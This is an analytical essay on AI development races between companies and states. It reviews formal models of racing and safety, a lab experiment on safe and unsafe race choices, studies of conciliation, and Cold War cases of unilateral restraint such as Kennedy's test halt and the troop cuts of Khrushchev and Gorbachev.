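A formula such as Δ/e assumes that both sides know the size of the gap. *Racing to the precipice* concludes that a race becomes more dangerous the more the teams know about each other. A leader that learns its lead is very small has to cut its safety accordingly, whereas a leader unsure of its lead might have been more careful.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but drastically reduce safety to win when they learn that they are close. In most cases, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when they are private. Races in their model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

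This gives a leader with a wide margin a reason to reveal that margin to the laggard before slowing down. A working paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, adds that a competitor may put too much into capability when it overestimates its rival. A laggard that exaggerates its progress may therefore make the leader less willing to hold back.

Secrecy creates a different problem when competitors are already pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can therefore race unnoticed for the whole lag. If the lag is L, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The lead persists even if the rival then starts racing, because both have the same top speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive. When the effective hazard is low, firms cannot sustain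 pacing, however short the lag. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a certain maximum. When the hazard is high, they can sustain it at any lag because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

Under their formula, a firm gains more from cheating the longer its rival takes to detect it. With the values of g, α and β from the example above, their discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard of 0.75, halfway between the cutoffs, continued pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival detects it at once, and its value approaches 0.44 as the detection lag grows. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.27 units, where a unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. These units don't translate into months, but in this case pacing breaks down if a firm can hide more than about a quarter of a unit's work.

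Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag. Companies can invite such evaluators in, but a government that did so would let its rival, or someone its rival trusts, see what its most advanced systems can do, and that information may have military value.

### How much of the racing comes from the contest

Competitors go faster than they would if they coordinated, both because each wants the prize and because each ignores part of the danger it creates for the others. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three identical companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same pace for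 all three in their joint interest, getting there would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The model calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, but a racing company requires 8.3%. Of that, 0.25% reflects ordinary impatience for profits, and another 0.5% arises because the company counts only its own third of the danger. The remaining 7.5% arises because a month's delay worsens its odds of winning.

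These proportions are less informative about real companies than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The contest therefore accounts, by construction, for whatever part of that spending impatience and shared danger do not explain.

The split also depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after each company counts all the danger from its own research closes only 39%. The average is 65%. The causes reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will run larger risks for the same prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average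 share falls to 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

Unilateral restraint has a limited effect in this model. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. With N competitors, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving company keeps anyway, and they speed up if it is less.

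The formula gives zero for two competitors, so a single rival would ease off a little whatever the size of the prize. As in the patent race, a competitor that is pulling ahead has less to gain from more speed. This is mildly encouraging for a contest between two states, but the competitors in Gan's model start level. The formula covers only small departures from a tie, so it cannot show whether a laggard would ease off if a leader with a long lead slowed down.

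### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they built their model for firms, and some of the differences make restraint easier for a state. Firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society, and a government presumably cares about its citizens' lives. Other differences make restraint harder. A government may fear that a defeat would leave the country at its rival's mercy, which is a larger loss than a market, and no one could impose a common rule on both countries.

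The laggard's programme may also be dangerous. Gan's two-country model includes this risk, with the laggard's safety knowledge growing at half the leader's rate. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, the chance falls to 29%, only slightly above the 27% if both pause.

That is the strongest result in these models for unilateral restraint by the leader, but it depends on an assumption that is easy to doubt. Gan assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's programme, for example by some defensive intervention. Even if both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 79% without this assumption, compared with 7% with it.

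The leader can lose its lead if it stays slow for too long. In a simplified version of the model, the laggard never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the laggard could through its own research alone. If the leader halted, a laggard that had the same computing power and didn't need the leader's discoveries would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months in Gan's main example.

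The timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its length. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. For a country without a rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a racing laggard, it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows late, when its systems are most capable, and the laggard catches up. If the leader instead slows research to the constant level that best balances global risk against delay without losing its lead, the chance of catastrophe is 57%. The laggard's programme accounts for 33 of those percentage points, more than the leader's. In this model, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint by the laggard would make both countries safer.

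## Experiments on conciliation and risk-taking from ahead and from behind

Race models assume that each competitor works out its best speed. Experimenters can instead put people in a race and observe how they act when ahead, when behind, or when the other side makes a peaceful move.

### A race in which only the winner can be hurt

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 of the people recruited online, in 172 pairs. The two players in each pair acted as companies in a technology race. In every round, both chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's choices, earnings and progress. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

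The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Each round paid little by comparison. Two players who chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4.

Players who won or tied, but not those who lost, could also suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

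The table applies the payoff formulas to players who never change their choice. It gives a player's average total earnings, in units.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, both players do best if both are Safe, and neither gains by switching to Unsafe for the whole race. But in this comparison, a player who expects the other to be Unsafe does better by being Unsafe too, even when the winner is then 90% likely to lose everything.

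### Who took the risks

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured by the gamble they picked in a separate task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

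The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the eight-point difference may partly reflect who took part. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The findings about position come from analyses chosen after the original predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This estimate is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round, each step of lead reduces the odds by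 only about a fifth, and the result is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

The pattern also depends on what the players have just done. After both had chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that each step of lead *raised* the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 23%, though Fernández Domingos and Han did not report a test of that combined figure. In a simpler analysis that ignores such combinations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data support. A narrower reading is that when both sides have been holding back, the one behind is more likely to stop doing so.

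All players started level, so a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Leaders were therefore disproportionately people inclined to take risks, which could hide any caution that a lead produces. Assigning leads at random before the first round would have avoided this problem, and would also have better resembled a contest in which one country starts with more AI chips.

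The opponent's last move mattered more than position. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But the odds rose by only a third (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for some pairs racing more than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

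Comparing the two effects suggests roughly how a laggard might respond to a leader's restraint. In the main analysis, a player two steps behind a Safe opponent was about as likely to choose Unsafe as a level player whose opponent had just been Unsafe. In the registered analysis, being one step behind was enough to produce the same result. If states behaved similarly, a leader's restraint would have the least influence on a rival that was far behind, because the rival's wish to catch up would offset the leader's example.

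### Strategies that copy the opponent

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model to calculate which strategies spread when people tend to copy those who earn more. Of its four strategies, one always chooses Safe and one always chooses Unsafe. The other two repeat the opponent's previous choice and differ only in whether they start with Safe or Unsafe.

The simulated players occasionally compare their earnings with another player's and may adopt that player's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and β is how strongly earnings influence the decision. When β is 2, a player will almost certainly copy someone who earns three units more. When β is 0.01, a player will copy someone who earns 50 units more only 62% of the time. Players also occasionally switch at random.

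With β at 2, always choosing Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an Unsafe start dominates at 60%, and copying after a Safe start dominates at 90%. That version predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90%, where real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The best-fitting version sets β at 0.01 and has more random switching, so much of its behaviour is noise. It reproduces the general pattern across the three groups, but matching three medians is a weak test. None of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead, so the fit is not evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

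The model is more useful for showing what happens to a player who holds back whatever the rival does. The rival can choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that rival's chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, or 10% when the maximum is 90%. Unconditional restraint is therefore never stable in this model. This result depends on the players starting even. A leader that began several steps ahead could ignore one Unsafe choice by its rival and still win, which is the advantage that a lead is supposed to give a state considering a pause.

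When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can even earn more by staying behind. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start. The player gives up the prize but avoids the setback that threatens the winner. A lagging state could reason the same way if an AI disaster would harm only the country that caused it, but staying behind would not protect it from a disaster that harmed both.

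### Responses to conciliation

The race experiment tested whether people match a rival's choices, but the players could not announce a peaceful policy and explain it. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested such announcements in experiments on Osgood's plan for reducing tension through a series of unilateral steps.

In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 people, half of them women, played 30 trials against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten trials and every time in the last ten. In the middle ten, it either continued as before or followed Osgood's plan, announcing conciliatory moves, carrying them out and sometimes retaliating. Some participants chose before the opponent, some after it and some at the same time.

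The conciliator took more risk when it moved first, because the participant could then take advantage of a cooperative move already made. Lindskold found that the plan increased cooperation even when the conciliator moved first. This is encouraging for unilateral restraint, since a state that slows down first also commits itself before it knows what its rival will do.

However, the conciliator was a program that always ended up cooperating fully. *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) used the same sequence, with 48 participants and handwritten notes from the opponent. The conciliator could not turn hostile in either experiment once it had won the participant's trust, so the results are weak evidence about a rising state that may be cooperating only until it is stronger. The conciliator would also sometimes punish participants, so a state whose pause has left it unable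 to respond would not be following the same plan.

Moving first is also different from being weak. A strong state can move first and lose little if its rival takes advantage, while a weak one may be in danger even if both move together. Lindskold's 1979 result shows that a side can expose itself by moving first and still get a response, but it does not show that people respond equally to the strong and the weak.

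In *Power Processes in Bargaining*, Lawler (1992) deals more directly with unequal strength. He draws on a programme of bargaining research for a theory that defines power as what one party is able to do to the other, whether or not it does it. He proposes that people use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones when power is unequal than when it is equal, and that conciliation becomes more common as the total power in the relationship grows. By this theory, two states that could both do each other great harm with AI would be more conciliatory than two that could do little, provided neither was much stronger.

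Lawler's theory concerns how often people conciliate, so it does not show whether a strong party's concession gets a better response than a weak party's. But it suggests that a wide gap makes both sides less likely to show restraint, which fits Bidgood and Revill's advice to take unilateral steps when rivals are at a similar stage.

### The same gesture, read differently

Survey experiments give reasons to doubt that people respond to peaceful acts as a simple signalling model predicts. In such a model, a peaceful act that a hostile state would be less likely to take should make every observer more trusting.

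*Quick on the Draw* reports an experiment on how a representative sample of Americans judged another country's troop movements. Respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If people judged AI policy the same way, a state would gain little trust from a long pause and could lose a lot by resuming work. Repeated pauses and restarts might then leave it less trusted than if it had never paused.

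Prior beliefs also affect who is persuaded. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinion further apart.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose one observer thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a rival is trustworthy. This observer expects a trustworthy rival to slow its AI development with probability 0.6 and a hostile one with probability 0.1. If the rival slows down, the observer's trust should rise to 0.9. A second observer starts at 0.3 and thinks a hostile rival would be just as likely as a trustworthy one to slow down, as a trick. The second observer's trust stays at 0.3, so the gap between them doubles. A signal that required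 a greater sacrifice would help only if the second observer agreed that a hostile state would be less willing than a trustworthy one to send it.

In both surveys, Americans answered questions about the actions of other countries. The results are therefore better evidence of how the American public might interpret a Chinese AI slowdown than of how anyone in China might interpret an American one. They suggest that a laggard trying to reassure the United States faces sceptics whom its restraint may not persuade, in addition to the suspicion that it simply ran out of chips. Separate evidence is needed on whether Chinese observers have the same biases about the United States.

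### From players to governments

Experiments like these can show that a pattern does not require hatred between the players, a military establishment or a history of war. For example, strangers racing for £2 chose Unsafe more than half the time. Experiments can also separate causes that always occur together in history, as Lindskold did by changing only the order of play.

These studies are much less useful for predicting what a government will do. A player who loses a race gives up a small bonus, and nobody else suffers. A government has advisers, domestic opponents and a population to protect, and it may spend years deciding. Players also saw each other's moves as soon as both had moved, whereas a government might not discover for months that its rival had broken a pause. The surveys avoid the problem of small payments but measure public opinion, and officials who read intelligence reports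 may judge the same act differently. Governments still answer to the public, however, so public scepticism could make it politically risky to respond to a rival's restraint even if officials found it convincing.

In both the race experiment and Lindskold's work, people often responded to restraint with restraint. The findings differ on how much a sceptical public, or a competitor anxious about falling behind, would weaken that response. Lindskold's participants reciprocated when a conciliator had put itself at risk, while the race results suggest, on weaker evidence, that a player who is behind will be harder to hold to mutual restraint. The leader may therefore risk less by showing restraint first, but its rival may be less likely to reciprocate, particularly if the lead is wide.

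A smaller gap might make a response more likely, as Lawler's theory implies, but it could also make the race more dangerous, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because its players started level and could gain at most half a step on each other per round.

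## Cold War cases of restraint from strength and from weakness

During the Cold War, two governments tried restraint with their national security at stake, unlike the players in these experiments. They tried it both when ahead and when behind, and only Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests got a quick response in kind.

| Episode | Who was ahead | What the restraining state gave up | How the rival explained it | What followed |
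|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, the only nuclear power | Nothing until international controls were working | A way to keep the American monopoly | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | The United States, in warheads and missiles | Atmospheric tests, as long as others also refrained | An opening for a treaty | Soviet steps within days, and a partial test ban |
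| Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1955–60 | The United States in nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union in soldiers | Soldiers, but few modern weapons | A need for labour, and propaganda | No matching American cut |
| Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87 | The United States in technology, the Soviet Union in number of warheads | All nuclear tests for about 18 months | Propaganda after a busy series of tests | The United States kept testing |

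### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had about ten atomic bombs and no other country had any. That June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onward, and inspect the rest. Permanent members of the Security Council could not veto punishment for states that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

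The dispute was largely about the order of these steps. Under the American plan, other countries would have to admit inspectors and give up work on a bomb while the United States still had its own. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted states to ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet Union saw the American sequence as a way to prolong the US monopoly, under an authority in which the United States could expect a friendly majority.

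The plan offered future restraint, but the United States gave up nothing while it waited for an answer. It kept making bombs and exploded two at Bikini Atoll that July. A leader that wanted to keep its monopoly could have made the same offer, so Moscow could learn little from it. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped it. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence of how he would have responded if the Americans had stopped production first.

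### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

By 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 4,000. American officials had announced in late 1961 that the United States was ahead in long-range missiles, so both governments knew it was stronger. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He hoped the halt would help bring about a treaty.

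According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech, and within ten days of it negotiators agreed on a hotline between the two governments. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests during the treaty negotiations. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

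Neither side gave up much. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous year and could still test underground. Khrushchev may have given up even less by ending bomber production. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 433d NSC Meeting*, from January 1960, records that the CIA had observed "the virtual cessation of bomber production" in the Soviet Union. If the CIA was right, production had almost stopped three years before Khrushchev gave it up in response to Kennedy.

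By Kydd's reasoning, steps that sacrificed so little should have persuaded nobody, since a hostile state would take them too. They could still help two governments that already wanted a treaty. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and Kennedy's announcement may have changed those expectations without revealing much about American intentions. He announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had agreed to talks in Moscow on a test ban, so Soviet interest in a ban came before the American halt.

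The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed these exchanges in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), and they seemed to confirm Osgood's ideas. But the exchanges had slowed by autumn. In a passage quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, Etzioni explained that Western hopes for further measures had risen higher than the administration wanted, that West Germany was objecting bitterly, and that an election year was approaching. Khrushchev had also begun to propose steps. If Washington did not reciprocate, it would weaken the new mood, but if it did, it "could lose control of the experiment". If a leading state begins with a step of its own choosing, its rival may therefore choose the next one.

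McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he had not heard of Osgood's GRIT procedure at the time and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The episode is therefore a poor test of GRIT, which requires a planned series of steps.

The Soviet Union also continued to catch up. In 1963 it had far fewer land-based long-range missiles than the United States, but by about 1970 it had more. The test halt did not cover missiles, so this broke no promise. But a leading state cannot assume that a rival matching its restraint in one area will accept second place in the others.

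### Khrushchev's troop cuts

The Soviet Union announced a cut of 640,000 men in August 1955 and another of 1.2 million in May 1956. It announced a further cut of 300,000 in January 1958, and *This Day In History* puts the total since 1955 at nearly 2 million. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told a Mexican newspaper in June 1956 that his country had begun to disarm unilaterally and hoped the Western powers would do the same, according to the news report *No Possibility of War*.

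Western observers mostly thought that Moscow needed the workers. In August 1955 The Spectator's *A Spectator's Notebook* (1955) described the first cut as one of those acts that "go over well in the West, without amounting to very much", and expected the men to go into a failing farm economy. That month the American secretary of state told the West German leader, in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to Chancellor Adenauer*, that Soviet policies came from weakness and failure, and that the cut proved the Soviet Union needed more productive labour.

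Dulles concluded that Washington should ask for more, since Moscow could be made to give concessions if it wanted a respite. He saw a good chance of German unification on Adenauer's terms within a couple of years "if we are stout". Jervis's deterrence model predicts this reaction.

The 1956 cut was harder to dismiss. In its *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956), the CIA calculated that the first two cuts together came to about 46% of Soviet armed personnel and would significantly reduce immediate combat capability. But the agency expected Moscow to buy major weapons much as planned, possibly spending twice as much on equipment for each remaining soldier, and to keep about eight million trained reserves. It thought the decision reflected the nuclear stalemate and might have had both political and economic motives.

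According to notes from *Pre-press conference briefings* (1956), President Eisenhower said the Soviets were only starting a "new look" like the one the United States had adopted a couple of years earlier, when it began to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. In his reply to Bulganin that August, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1956), Eisenhower welcomed the Soviet cut but pointed out that the United States had been reducing its own forces since 1945, except during the Korean War. He doubted that reductions each government made in its own interest would do much to end the fear of war, and again asked for aerial inspection, which Moscow had rejected as an intelligence operation.

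Taiwan Review's *Foreign Press Opinion* (1956) reprinted many similar objections from American newspapers. The New York Times noted that the cut would bring Soviet forces down from more than 4 million to about 2.8 million, the level the United States had already reached. The Christian Science Monitor called it an army cut, not an arms cut. Dulles remarked that he would rather have the Russians doing guard duty than making atomic bombs.

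The cuts may have had a small effect on American policy. In May 1956 a U.S. House committee removed $1.1 billion from a foreign aid bill, and Eisenhower's briefing notes record a suggestion that the Soviet announcement had influenced the decision. This gave officials who already suspected propaganda a reason to be more suspicious. In Britain, Hansard (1956) records that the prime minister declined to propose a high-level disarmament conference in response.

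In January 1960 Khrushchev announced another troop cut, of 1.2 million men, this time claiming to act from strength. TIME's *Russia with Epaulets Off* described him as "jauntily telling the world" that the Soviet missile lead was large enough for him to disarm, but pointed to a manpower shortage. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to launch. The Press reported in *Soviet Strength "Not Reduced"* (1960) that his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told officers the cuts would "in no way reduce their might or their firepower".

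Malinovsky's claim made the troop cut look like one that even a hostile state could safely make, but if Khrushchev had admitted that he needed the men in factories, the cut would have looked forced. A lagging state faces the same problem when it boasts of its strength to make its restraint look voluntary, and the boast may also alarm the leading state into speeding up.

Khrushchev's private reasons, now known, partly support the sceptics. In December 1959 he proposed to his colleagues a cut of 1 to 1.5 million men even if no other country followed (Khrushchev 1959, *Khrushchev to the CPSU CC Presidium about a Further Reduction*). He argued that missiles and nuclear weapons made a large army unnecessary, and that the cut would help the economy, raise Soviet prestige and reduce tension. He expected Western countries that kept large armies to drain their budgets. By this reasoning the Soviet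 Union would gain whether or not its rivals reciprocated, so the cut involved little sacrifice, even though he sincerely wanted less tension.

Khrushchev had to overcome opposition to the troop cut at home. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reports that during a sleigh ride in early 1960, an American diplomat called the cut a sensible way to release men who were neither productive nor needed for defence. Khrushchev replied that he had needed all his authority to persuade the Soviet military. He suspended the cuts in July 1961, as tension rose over Berlin and Kennedy increased American military spending.

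### Holsti's study of Dulles

Dulles's letter raises the question of whether any Soviet concession could have changed his mind. The political scientist Holsti (1962) investigated this question in *The belief system and national images* by measuring how Dulles's judgements of the Soviet Union changed over his six years in office. Holsti assumed that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may be inaccurate, and that their wider beliefs shape that image.

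Holsti collected 434 documents from 1953 to 1959, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, and drew from them 3,584 evaluative statements about the Soviet Union. He used a method Osgood had helped to develop, which breaks a text into simple assertions and scores how favourable or unfavourable each one is and how strongly it is put. He sorted the assertions onto four scales.

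| Scale | What it measured | Number of assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet policy | From friendly to hostile | 2,246 |
| Soviet capabilities | From strong to weak | 732 |
| Soviet success | From satisfied to frustrated | 290 |
| General character | From good to bad | 316 |

He averaged the scores by period and checked which scales rose and fell together. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, and both correlations were strong. Dulles's judgement of the Soviet Union's general character had almost no correlation with how hostile he thought its policy was. Friendlier behaviour therefore lowered his estimate of Soviet power without improving his opinion of the country.

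Holsti found that Dulles attributed Soviet troop cuts to economic weakness and warned that the released men might make more dangerous weapons. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1955 to withdraw from Austria, Dulles attributed the decision to the failure of its policy in Europe and strain at home. Holsti's work led to the "inherent bad faith" model, in which an observer assumes that an opponent is hostile and dismisses contrary evidence as a trick or a sign of weakness.

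In the private letter to Adenauer, Dulles doubted reports that the Soviet Union was stationing troops in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but wrote that even if they were true, they would be "evidence of fear not of confidence". He could thus explain both Soviet troop reductions and Soviet deployments as signs of weakness. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles*, which examines Soviet disarmament efforts as one of three cases, calls such arguments "self-sealing" because their advocate can reinterpret any objection as support.

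But the correlations don't prove that Dulles was biased. If the Soviet Union really became friendlier when it was weak, an accurate observer would have produced the same pattern. The CIA and much of the press also gave economic reasons for the troop cuts, and Khrushchev's memorandum shows that these were among his real motives. In January 1960, after Dulles's death, his brother Allen, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council that the cut made sense because Soviet industry was short of men.

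Such a belief can blunt a signal even when the observer reasons correctly. In the earlier worked example, with a 0.5 chance of a shortage, the observer's trust rose only from 0.30 to 0.38. With a 0.9 chance, a trustworthy state would hold back with probability 0.96 and a hostile one with probability 0.91, so trust would rise only to 0.31. If Dulles made a mistake, it was being too sure that weakness explained the cuts. Showing that he was too sure would take evidence that he could not have explained by weakness.

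Holsti also relies mainly on Dulles's public statements, and a secretary of state had reasons to keep allies and Congress alarmed. The letter to Adenauer suggests that Dulles held similar views in private, though he also needed to reassure an anxious ally. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, argues that Eisenhower and Dulles did change their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, after years of change following Stalin's death in 1953. If so, a suspicious government can eventually revise its view, but a lagging state that slows down in a fast AI race may not have three years to wait.

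### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. It did not, but he extended the halt several times. The United States carried out roughly twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year.

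The Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States in 1985, but it was behind in computing and electronics, its economy was struggling, and it feared the American missile defence research that President Reagan had begun two years earlier.

Reagan's officials said that Soviet laboratories had just completed a busy series of tests and could stop with little loss, while American laboratories were still developing warheads for new weapons. They recalled that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961 with a large series of tests, and they doubted that they could detect every small explosion underground. They also argued that the United States would need to test nuclear weapons as long as it relied on them for deterrence.

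That last argument would have given Reagan a reason to refuse even if he had been certain that Gorbachev was sincere.

Gorbachev made the Soviet halt in nuclear testing easier to verify. In 1986 his government let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, install seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. A similar step in AI would be letting foreigners see that working chips are idle. The Soviet step did not change American policy. The instruments could help show that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but not that stopping was a sacrifice.

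The Soviet moratorium had more influence on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviet Union also refrained from larger ones. The House dropped the demand that October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Formal talks on testing began only in November 1987, months after the moratorium ended.

### How far the pattern holds

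The contrast between strength and weakness rests mainly on Kennedy's success, since the Baruch Plan also came from the stronger side and failed. Four cases chosen because they differ cannot show how often either kind of restraint works. In all four, the United States was the stronger state and the Soviet Union the weaker, so Soviet secrecy, American politics or the temperaments of particular leaders could each have produced the same contrast.

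Kennedy's success had other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war eight months earlier, which gave both leaders a reason to reduce the danger regardless of which country was ahead. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow for bitter talks in July 1963 when American and British negotiators arrived to discuss the test ban. A treaty would put pressure on China, which was working on its own bomb. Given these motives, Khrushchev might have responded the same way to an equal, so the American lead may have mattered less than it appears.

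Two further cases suggest the opposite. The United States had an advanced biological weapons programme in 1969, when President Nixon renounced such weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In December 1988 Gorbachev, whose country was plainly in economic trouble, announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, including the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Many Western observers treated this as real evidence that Soviet aims had changed.

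Economic need could explain Gorbachev's 1988 cut as easily as Khrushchev's, so weakness alone did not make restraint unconvincing. An important difference was that Gorbachev withdrew the tanks that an invasion of Western Europe would have required, while Khrushchev kept his modern weapons. This fits the logic of costly signals better than a rule that restraint works from strength and fails from weakness. By the same logic, to make its restraint convincing, a laggard in AI would have to give up work that a hostile state would badly want to keep, even if everyone knew it was short of money or chips.

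It also mattered whether a rival could verify the restraint. Atmospheric tests leave radioactive debris that other countries can detect, so each side would soon have known if the other had broken the 1963 halt. Soldiers were harder to count. In May 1956 The Economist noted that the last official Soviet figure for all armed manpower was only 2 million, which would have left a force smaller than Britain's after the announced cuts. In 1960 Khrushchev gave a figure of 3,623,000, while the American estimate was 4,265,000, according to the CIA's *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960). The difference of 642,000 was slightly larger than the entire cut of 1955.

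AI progress is harder to observe than nuclear tests or troop numbers. A developer can improve a model inside an ordinary data centre without leaving physical evidence such as fallout, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the progress it gives up by holding back. The closest parallel to a nuclear test halt would be a halt to very large training runs, which use enough electricity and hardware that outsiders might detect them. But the state could move the freed chips and researchers to other work, as with Khrushchev's soldiers, and its rival would have to judge how much capability the state had really given up.

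## How much of its lead the United States would give up by slowing down

AI progress has no agreed unit, so most analysts measure the American lead in time. They take the best Chinese model, find an earlier American model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months. A government deciding how long it could slow down would plan very differently with a three-month lead than with a ten-month one.

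### Why the estimates differ

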